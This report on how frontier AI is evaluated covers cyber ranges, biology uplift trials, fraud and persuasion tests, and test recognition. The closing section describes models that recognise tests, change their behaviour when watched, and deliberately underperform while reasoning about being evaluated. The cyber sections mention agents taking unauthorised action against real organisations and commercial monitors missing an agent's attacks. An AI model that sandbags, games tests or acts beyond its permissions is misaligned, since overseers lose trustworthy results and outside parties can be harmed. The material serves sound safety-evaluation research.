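The remedy is to tune on one set of tasks and test on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test, which evaluators should not look at while tuning. With 50 tasks, the final set would contain only 10 to 15, so a few lucky runs could noticeably change the score. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. The institute can't sensibly divide one long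 network attack into three sets, so it needs other simulated networks for tuning.

UK AISI's protocol starts with a baseline and a pilot study. The baseline lets evaluators tell whether a change helped. Its researchers report techniques that failed as well as those that worked, which saves colleagues from repeating the failures. The network asks evaluators to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, including any settings they later discarded. Readers can then see how much effort went into the final score.

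The evaluators should decide in advance when to stop tuning. For example, they might stop after ten working days, or earlier if five changes in a row add less than 2 points on the tuning tasks. Without a stopping rule, they might keep working on a model they expect to be dangerous and give up too soon on one they expect to be safe. They should also fix the number of attempts and the token limit for the final test in advance.

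The report should state the scaffold, the limits on tokens and attempts, any feedback the model received, and whether its safeguards were on. Many published results leave these details out. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reviewed 61 sources of benchmark scores and found that 69% gave no token limit and 56% didn't state the number of runs per task.

### Equal conditions or best effort

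Evaluators comparing models have a reason to give them all the same prompts and scaffold, but doing so can still favour one model. A prompt tuned on one model may work better for that model than for others, and a scaffold that discards hidden reasoning does the most harm to models that depend on that reasoning. If evaluators tailor the prompts and scaffold to each model instead, the results may partly reflect how much work they put into each one.

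The network would always hold the scoring constant, but how far it standardised prompts and settings would depend on the purpose of the test. For tracking progress over time, it makes sense to use a shared scaffold and a wide range of matched budgets, because otherwise a better scaffold could be mistaken for a better model. For a decision about releasing one model, the institute should try to get the best performance it can from that model, since an attacker won't handicap it to keep a comparison fair. The airline is choosing a product, so it should test each agent in the set-up its supplier recommends and hold the cost per request equal.

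When a test has to serve more than one purpose, evaluators can publish both results, as ARC Prize now does by separately labelling scores from the shared scaffold and from the developers' own features. Evaluators can also spend the same time tuning each model, such as ten days, instead of using the same settings for all of them. Even then, the model they know best has an advantage, because their earlier experience with it doesn't count towards the ten days.

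## Testing cyber capability with challenges and simulated networks

Among the serious harms that evaluators test for, a cyber attack is the easiest to stage. An evaluator can install a company's software on spare machines, let an agent attack it, and restore everything from a saved copy. The agent has to take the same steps it would on the real network, nobody gets hurt, and a program can check whether the agent reached the protected data. It is harder to copy the company's forgotten old machines and its staff, including the people who watch for intruders.

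### From questions to live systems

Evaluators use five main kinds of cyber test, and each leaves something out.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model knows how attacks and defences work | Whether it can carry out an attack |
| Single hacking challenges | It can find and exploit one weakness in a small system | Finding a way through a network and staying unnoticed |
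| Known vulnerabilities in real software | It can exploit flaws that exist outside the test | Flaws nobody has published, and everything after the break-in |
| Cyber ranges | It can link many steps across a network | Usually defenders, real users and old equipment |
| Live systems, with the owner's permission | It can find weaknesses that nobody planted | A known right answer, and the freedom to let the agent cause damage |

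*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute moved from graded questions to hacking challenges. In these "capture the flag" exercises, the designer hides a string of characters on a vulnerable server, and the agent passes if it returns the string. Public challenges come with a human baseline, because hundreds of people may have competed to solve them, but competitors also post their solutions online. UK AISI therefore commissions its own challenges and has people attempt them.

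A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close the agent came. To find out, an expert may watch the agent work and suggest things to try when it gets stuck. An agent that finishes after one small hint is much closer to succeeding alone than one that needs help throughout.

Most of these challenges run only on Linux servers, whereas company networks also use Windows. The machines can usually all reach each other, so the agent can map the whole system with a quick scan. The challenges contain few false leads and rarely include realistic monitoring. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* uses multi-stage scenarios instead, because isolated tasks don't capture how the steps of a real campaign depend on each other.

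UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results from May 2026 in which Claude Mythos Preview completed the institute's six longest single tasks on every attempt. Each of those tasks would take an expert roughly 8 to 12 hours. But a version of the same model finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in only 6 of 10 attempts. The attack would take a person about 20 hours, so its greater length may account for some of the difference.

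In tests on known vulnerabilities, such as CVE-Bench, the designer installs a version of a real program with a published flaw, and the agent has to exploit it. The flaw is authentic, but the agent knows there is something to find and may have read about it in training. Its results also depend on whether it can see the source code. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview overlooked 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, and the reduction grew to 55% with access to the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. An evaluator should therefore provide the source code only if the attacker in the threat model would have it.

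### How UK AISI builds a range

Cyber ranges existed long before language models, but Ghanem found few that suited the institute's purpose. Many were built to train people, so each exercise demonstrated one weakness and gave the player few ways to go wrong. He suspects that good ranges are scarce because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

UK AISI runs its ranges as virtual machines on powerful servers. This lets its engineers mix operating systems, put firewalls between parts of the network, install real monitoring software and control which machines can reach which others. They can also spread clues across the network, such as a document on one machine that describes how another part is set up. Ghanem notes that programs that automatically assemble ranges from a stock of weaknesses have trouble producing this kind of coherence.

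The Last Ones is a simulated network of about 20 machines in four separate sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no passwords. The designers planted a chain of weaknesses, each of which helps the agent reach the next part of the network. Because they know the route, they can divide it into 32 steps and nine milestones and see where each model gets stuck. A real attacker has no guarantee that a route exists and has to decide when to stop spending money on the search.

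Failure at an early step in a chain can also hide the ability that a range is meant to measure. UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. An early version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* therefore warns against concluding that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. Starting some runs halfway along the chain would test that ability directly.

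The figure of 20 human hours for The Last Ones is an estimate. Even for UK AISI's single tasks, the institute timed experts on just over a third and relied on judgement for the rest, with few timings for the longest tasks. Human time is also an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for a model, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and can easily complete some that people find hard.

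The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. This was a large omission by the institute's own standards, since Ghanem said in early 2025 that the ability to avoid detection was probably the first thing he would want to check. A monitored range would also help defenders, because the transcripts would show them what an AI attack looks like on a network.

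### Results on the first two ranges

In March 2026, UK AISI published tests of seven models on the two ranges. No model had completed either range at that point, but the results changed quickly over the next two months.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | Not completed |
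| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps on The Last Ones, but three of its ten runs completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Those failed runs typically got only a little further than Opus 4.6, which averaged 16. Mythos Preview's higher average came mostly from the three runs that got past whatever stopped the others, which readers could not tell from the average alone.

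The two figures for GPT-5.5 come from different dates. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and The Decoder reported 2 of 10, from UK AISI's first account. In a post later in May, the institute reported 3 of 10 without explaining the change. It described the figures as its latest results, so it may have repeated the attempts or scored them again. The later figure is better to cite, with its date, but a difference of one run in ten doesn't affect any conclusion about the model.

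The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones could be due to chance. If both had a true success rate of 45%, their results over ten attempts each would still differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. UK AISI points out that capabilities can jump without a new product release, so evaluators need to record the exact version they test.

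### A network with no planted way in

UK AISI had already concluded in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models. It then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It published the Zero Energy results in December. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether models can find and exploit an attack path that nobody deliberately put there.

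The network has three separate systems of Windows accounts, one each for the company's offices, network managers and researchers. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the agent receives only a goal, which is to gain administrative control of the research section.

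The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. Models solved it the first time UK AISI used it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The fastest run took five hours.

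| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports these counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an infrastructure fault cut short one more run by GPT-6 Astra. The transcripts are as important as the counts. They show that the two successful models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

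Failures are harder to interpret when evaluators leave out the planted route. If all three models had failed, UK AISI could not have known whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are evidence about that model only because the other two succeeded. Evaluators also have no predefined steps for awarding partial credit, so they have to read the transcripts to learn how far a failed run got.

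An error in the range's router settings made the attack easier than UK AISI had intended. The models could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge, though they still had no passwords. Their successes therefore show that they can take over a hardened network from a position inside it, but not that they could have got in from outside. The next version of the range will have stronger isolation and will test attacks from inside and outside the network separately.

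The construction method also limited how realistic the defences could be. UK AISI turned off some Windows protections, including one that guards stored passwords, because they did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. This is a drawback of the design Ghanem described, which otherwise gives the engineers a lot of control.

The word "hardened" also needs a clear definition. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, whereas three months later UK AISI reported success in every completed run on a hardened network. The two organisations tested different systems and may have meant different things by the word. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two ways for a model to reach the company's "Critical" level, and one is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack "against hardened targets". Unless a developer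 specifies the protections a target must have, testing on a range can't establish whether a model has crossed that threshold.

### From a simulated network to a real one

Each difference between a range and a real attack can make the model look either more or less dangerous than it is.

| Difference from a real attack | Likely effect on the estimate of danger |
|---|---|
| Nobody responds to the intrusion | Too high |
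| The agent starts with access to the network | Too high, unless the attacker can easily get this access |
| The developer's safeguards are off | Too high for ordinary users of the public version |
| The designers planted a route (The Last Ones) | Too high |
| The token budget is limited and the scaffold is simple | Too low |
| No person helps the agent | Too low |
| There are no employees to deceive and no neglected old machines | Too low |

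Ordinary user traffic is hard to place in this table. It gives the attacking agent something to hide among, but it also fills the network with irrelevant information that the agent has to sort through.

The missing defenders could outweigh everything else. Suppose they have the same chance, d, of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. If a model completes the undefended range with probability r, its chance on the defended one is

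r × (1 − d)^32

For the later version of Mythos Preview, r is about 60%. If defenders stop 2% of steps, its success rate falls to 31%, and at 5% it falls to 12%. At 7% it would be about 6%, below the criminal group's 6.7% threshold in the earlier example. A modest defence could therefore reverse the institute's advice, but The Last Ones does not measure d, the share of steps that defenders stop. The formula is also too simple, because some steps are much easier to detect than others and a careful agent may learn to avoid detection.

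Separate tests suggest that models have made less progress on evasion. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on its network attack challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evasion, up from 51%. This is one comparison between two models, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that succeeds on an undefended network can also stay hidden.

How much the lack of defenders matters depends on the target in the threat model. A bank has people watching its network at all hours, but a mid-sized manufacturer may have nobody, so an undefended range can be a fair imitation of its network. UK AISI limited its claim about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems to which the attacker already has access.

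The NCSC drew a similarly limited conclusion from Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, and that it is possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

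But both ranges probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. UK AISI acknowledged that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved the results on Zero Energy. It also turned off internet access, which it had allowed in its cyber tests until agents in one test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in July.

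The effect of removing safeguards may be temporary. Haigh expects models that anyone can download to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, because such models have trailed the leading ones by four to six months. That forecast is uncertain, and UK AISI, which measured the gap in July, cautioned that its result did not predict whether downloadable models would repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

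### Tests on real systems

An evaluator can check some of these inferences on a real system if the owner agrees. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published in June 2026, describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine British government organisations used leading models to look for vulnerabilities. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some findings were critical, and the teams fixed them all. Others were already known and had additional protections around them.

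These teams scanned published source code rather than having an agent break into a working network, so the exercise tests only the search for weaknesses, with experts directing and checking the work. The number of findings also doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many weaknesses the code contained. The centre found that how teams organised the work mattered more than which leading model they used, and that models produced possible findings much faster than people could check them.

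UK AISI came closer to the conditions of a real network attack by testing models on its own research platform for two weeks. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) explains that the target was a staging copy, which engineers use to try out changes. It had the same defences as the working system but no real data or users. The imagined attacker had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other researchers' data.

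The institute compared three methods. In the first, a model read the source code and listed weaknesses. This produced the most reports of serious flaws, but experienced engineers found that many were less serious than the model had claimed or impossible to exploit. In the second, an agent worked alone on the staging system, and in the third, a security researcher approved each of the agent's actions. Both the second and third methods found a flaw that let an ordinary user reach other people's work through a chain of five steps. One model found the chain for less than £150 in tokens.

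Nobody had planted that chain, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The models could link several weaknesses on a network built for actual work, which supports the inference from ranges to real systems in one important respect. But the exercise involved a single organisation, and the agent started with legitimate access.

The staging system also had real monitoring, which The Last Ones lacked. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one detected some of it, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions. A range could use the same two products to estimate how often each step raises an alarm, but it would also need human responders to measure how often the alarm comes in time.

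## Testing for harms that cannot be staged: biology, chemistry, fraud and persuasion

Evaluators can let an agent break into a spare network, but they cannot grow a dangerous virus or defraud a pensioner to find out whether an AI system helps. Instead, they use proxy tasks, which are safe but require some of the same abilities, and infer from the results whether the system could contribute to the real harm. This inference can fail if the proxy leaves out whatever makes the real task hard, or if it tests a step that would not have stopped the attacker anyway. Persuasion is a partial exception, because researchers can measure, without harming anyone, what people do with real money after a conversation.

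### From exam questions to the laboratory bench

A threat model for a biological or chemical weapon includes learning what the work requires, planning it, doing it by hand and recovering from failures. Five kinds of test cover parts of that process.

| Test | Step it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert questions | Learning what the work requires | Whether a user would ask the right question and could act on the answer |
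| Protocol writing | Planning the experiments | Whether the plan works when a beginner follows it |
| Troubleshooting questions | Recovering from a failed experiment | Noticing the failure and describing it correctly |
| Harmless stand-in experiments | Working by hand | Whatever makes the dangerous material harder to get and handle |
| Randomised trials with people | Any of these steps, with a person doing the work | Attackers who are more skilled or persistent than the participants |

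None of them covers obtaining the dangerous material or using the finished weapon. Chemistry also requires different practical skills from biology, so a laboratory result in one field is weak evidence about the other.

Expert questions are the easiest test to run, but models now outscore human experts on them. On UK AISI's question sets, the experts scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models first matched those scores in 2024 and now exceed them by up to 60%. The experts had PhDs or equivalent professional experience, such as four years in biosecurity policy, so some may have spent little time in a laboratory. Short questions are also a poor test of how well a model can help with a whole project. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, sets out a separate method for testing models as scientific assistants.

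In a protocol test, the model writes instructions for an experiment and specialists mark them. Specialists can overlook an error that would ruin the experiment, so it is better to have someone carry out the instructions. In late 2024, UK AISI first saw models write protocols that experts judged accurate, and laboratory work has since shown that such protocols are feasible.

Troubleshooting questions describe a failed experiment, and the model has to work out what went wrong. The best known set is the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on parts of it, while recent models score between 55% and 61%. But an expert wrote each description in the correct technical terms, whereas a beginner whose cells are dying may not notice, or may not know which details to mention.

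To test practical work, evaluators replace the dangerous organism with a harmless one that needs similar handling. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that UK AISI's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model's help. Such success does not prove that the model was necessary, so evaluators also need similar people to attempt the same task without it.

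### A trial with 153 novices

A human uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without AI and compares their results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues describe what they call the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people in the Boston area spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Most were undergraduates, half studied a biological subject, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques.

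The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all of them. Hong and colleagues chose harmless materials that did not build on one another, so no participant could end up with anything dangerous. The drawback of this precaution was that nobody had to carry a single project from start to finish. Participants also didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain supplies.

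Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with misuse filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Software blocked AI tools for this group, including the AI summaries in search results, though four people later admitted to using them occasionally. Staff gave neither group technical help. The internet group could read discussion forums but not post in them, and had no email or messaging. A real novice could ask a stranger for advice, so these rules may have made the internet look less useful than it is.

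Choosing a comparison group will become harder because ordinary search engines now include AI answers. If the comparison group can see those answers, the trial measures only what a new model adds; measuring the total effect of AI requires blocking them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though a difference that large could still be chance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. That comparison is less trustworthy, because it depends on who kept attending as well as on the random assignment, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks.

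Final success was so rare that the researchers also recorded how far each person got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in difficulty and personal skill. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the model's assumptions, the probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

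### Why the trial leaves the question open

The interval is consistent with AI either hindering novices or helping them a lot. For the core sequence alone, the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of novices finish without AI, that interval implies that between 4.6% and 15.5% would finish with it. The trial was too imprecise to narrow this range, which matters a great deal to anyone worried about attackers.

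Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to roughly 12%.

The trial did make a very large effect from those models unlikely. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which 30 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts forecast the trial's results. Hong and colleagues give the predicted completion rates as 12% without AI and 27% with it, both far too high. The researchers had also expected novices to struggle with growing cells, which people usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half managed it without AI.

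The trial's results cannot safely be applied to later models. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new model in August, when the trial was nearly over. Later models may also give better advice, which would remove one of the obstacles participants met even if the novices were no more skilful. The chatbots often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and one of the trial's authors told Hindustan Times that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, analysed the transcripts and also found frequent bad advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. They concluded that a lack of practical know-how was not the only barrier.

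A lack of practical know-how was still part of the problem. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, ahead of any single model, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Many also made limited use of the models; 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have changed the result.

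The newest trial, by the AI developer Reflection, adds little. Novices spent five hours planning a hypothetical biological project, some with Reflection's Beam model and some with Kimi K3. Graders checked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain, and nobody did laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but acknowledges a small sample, a large outlier and results that were not statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong, because comparing two models can show which helps more, but measuring how much either one helps requires a group that uses neither. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

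Trials are slow compared with model releases. Four new leading models launched while the 2025 trial was running, according to one of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million, similar to some biology benchmarks, but took a team of four more than a year. He proposes running trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers can run before each release. This works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

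### How models can beat experts without helping novices much

The question sets and the trial measure different things. In a question set, the model gets a complete problem and is scored on its answer. In the trial, a person had to work out what to ask, judge the reply and follow it by hand, and could make a mistake at any step.

Some of the gap between what a model can do and what a novice can do with its help appears before any laboratory work begins. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, about half of what recent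 models score alone.

Small errors also accumulate over a long experiment. If a project involves ten independent decisions and the model's advice on each is right 90% of the time, all ten will be right only 35% of the time. A virologist would catch some of the errors, but a novice might not discover one until the experiment had failed two weeks later. A model could therefore beat experts on individual questions, yet most beginners who followed its advice could still fail.

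Developers' decisions about thresholds are also compatible with the trial. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times. A developer can reach that judgement if there is a credible possibility that someone could succeed, even without evidence that typical novices do. The trial does not rule out that possibility, because its interval extends to a 2.6-fold improvement and it measured typical rather than maximum performance.

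Averaging the 4.16 and the 1.42 into one figure for uplift would be a mistake. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests and laboratory studies, and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately. It also recommends reporting separate results for different kinds of user. A state laboratory may gain proportionally less from AI than a lone novice, but a small improvement there could matter more because the laboratory already has specialists and equipment.

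### Fraud, one stage at a time

Fraud can be tested without a laboratory, but evaluators still can't use real victims. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the help a criminal would get in preparing the crime. Working with police and policy experts at UK AISI, they divided fraud into six stages: planning, researching the target, creating false identities or documents, approaching and deceiving the victim, avoiding detection, and expanding to more victims. They wrote scenarios for romance scams, impersonating chief executives, and identity theft. Each scenario had three versions: one for a criminal with few technical skills, one for a criminal with programming knowledge, and one for an organised group.

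In each test, the model receives 12 fixed messages in one conversation, two for each stage. One set of messages states the criminal purpose openly, and another asks for the same information under an innocent pretext, such as research for a security talk. A language model then gives each reply two scores from 1 to 6. "Actionability" measures whether a criminal could use the material as it stands, and "information access" measures whether the reply offers more than a web search would. On both scales, a 1 means the tested model refused or did not respond.

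Across 14 models, 88.5% of replies scored 1 or 2 for actionability, meaning a refusal or generic information, and 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning ready-to-use material. Mai and colleagues conclude that current text models pose relatively little risk in this area.

That average probably understates what a criminal could get. Half the conversations announced the criminal purpose, which a real fraudster has no reason to do, and using an innocent pretext instead raised the actionability score by 0.86 points on average. Criminals can also download models whose safety training has been partly undone, and 22.5% of the replies from such models were ready to use.

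A refusal scores 1, so the results also mix ability with willingness. UK AISI found that larger and newer models did not score higher, and it attributes most of the differences to safety training. Only two models in the study had that training weakened, and both were small. It is therefore still unknown how much a leading model could help a fraudster if it didn't refuse.

Mai and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with web search. Experts judged what a search would have found, but nobody ran one. An uplift trial could fill this gap. Volunteers would prepare a fictitious scam, some with a model and some with a search engine, and police would score the results without knowing which was which. Researchers can also test whether a scam deceives people, if the targets agree to take part. As Mai and colleagues report, Heiding and Lermen found that phishing emails written by language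 models deceived 11% of a group of older volunteers.

### Persuasion with real money

Persuasion is easier to study because trying to change someone's mind about a policy is legal and common. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. Others had a neutral chat about something else, which showed how much ratings change without persuasion.

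The AI systems changed opinions by 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public did and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters did worse even though they chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later practised against the AI that had beaten them, but it still changed opinions by 4.1 points more than they did. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person.

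Answering on a rating scale costs participants no money, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The table shows the effects relative to a neutral chat.

| Outcome | AI | Human persuaders |
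|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion straight afterwards | 12.9 points | 7.3 points |
| Change in opinion 5 to 10 months later, same conversations | 1.9 points | 0.4 points, not detectable |
| Extra donation straight afterwards | 21.3p | 6.6p |
| Extra donation about 4.5 months later, from a new £1 | Not detectable | Not detectable |

The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money. The 14.7p gap is a more reliable result than the ratio, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The follow-up matters for threat models because a scammer needs the victim to act only once, while someone trying to change an election would have to reach people close to the vote or keep talking to them.

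Hackenburg and colleagues also examined why the AI had an advantage. Across the groups, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted most of the difference in persuasion, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner's claims were false. This makes the donation test more relevant to fraud than its harmless subject suggests, because a fraudster could also supply many false details.

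The donations were real, but other parts of the experiment were still proxies. The sum was small and came from a bonus rather than the donor's savings. Participants had volunteered for paid online conversations, whereas many targets of unwanted persuasion would stop replying. The researchers disabled pasting and prevented the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. This kept AI-written text out of the human group, but it may have slowed canvassers who normally keep prepared answers ready.

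### What evaluators withhold

Publishing a dangerous question with its correct answer helps would-be attackers. Results can be sensitive too, because they can show attackers where AI would help them most. Hong and colleagues published the laboratory trial after an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security had assessed the risks and authorised publication. They released the success criteria for their harmless tasks and their analysis code. Mai and colleagues give their fraud prompts and detailed marking rules only to verified researchers who ask.

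The conversations in the persuasion study contain nothing dangerous on their own, but thousands of transcripts labelled with how much each one changed the listener's views could be used to train a more persuasive model. Partly for this reason, and partly because the transcripts often contain personal data, Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 examples and withheld the rest. They released the measurements taken from the transcripts so outsiders can repeat the analysis.

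They can't check how those measurements were made, such as whether the program that counted factual claims counted them correctly. An evaluator can partly make up for this by giving the full material to a few independent specialists and publishing their criticisms, along with harmless sample tasks and how closely the human markers agreed. For a fraud test, the specialists might mark a hundred replies themselves. Mai and colleagues similarly compared their automatic marker with human experts. On actionability, the marker agreed with the experts less closely (0.72, where 1 is perfect) than the experts agreed with each other (0.85).

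## Whether the model can tell it is being tested

If a model notices that it is being tested and acts differently as a result, the test is a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, or its stated belief that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a model reliably follows its intended goals, because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

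### Why it threatens tests of behaviour most

Suppose the airline wants to know whether its agent ever invents a fare rule to get rid of a difficult customer. An agent that did this only with real customers would pass every test. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes both effects, so an evaluator who learns that a model recognised a test still doesn't know whether the result makes the model look better or worse than it is.

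Tests of ability are safer, because recognising a test doesn't give a model a skill it lacks. Many hacking challenges are openly labelled as exercises, which does no harm as long as the model tries its best. The result becomes unreliable if the model underperforms on purpose or uses its knowledge of the benchmark to cheat. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 2,419 cases of deliberate underperformance. In 99.3% of them, the model had reasoned explicitly about being evaluated, and it answered correctly when the researchers replaced that reasoning. The study was designed to induce this behaviour, so it shows that models can underperform deliberately but not how often they do.

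Evidence is mixed on how often models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, and another in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress such remarks, the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave. Evaluators can't assume a result from one model holds for another.

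### Cues in the environment and in the task

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish two things that can make a model suspect it is being tested. The first is the environment, which may contain giveaways such as artificial names, a mailbox with no history, a suspiciously convenient tool, or a customer whose messages read as if a language model wrote them. The second is the task. A model asked to retrain its own replacement has good reason to suspect a test, however convincing the environment is.

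The airline mostly has to worry that the environment will reveal the test, since changing a flight is an ordinary request. For the government institute, the task is the bigger risk, because few real users ask a model to take over a company's network.

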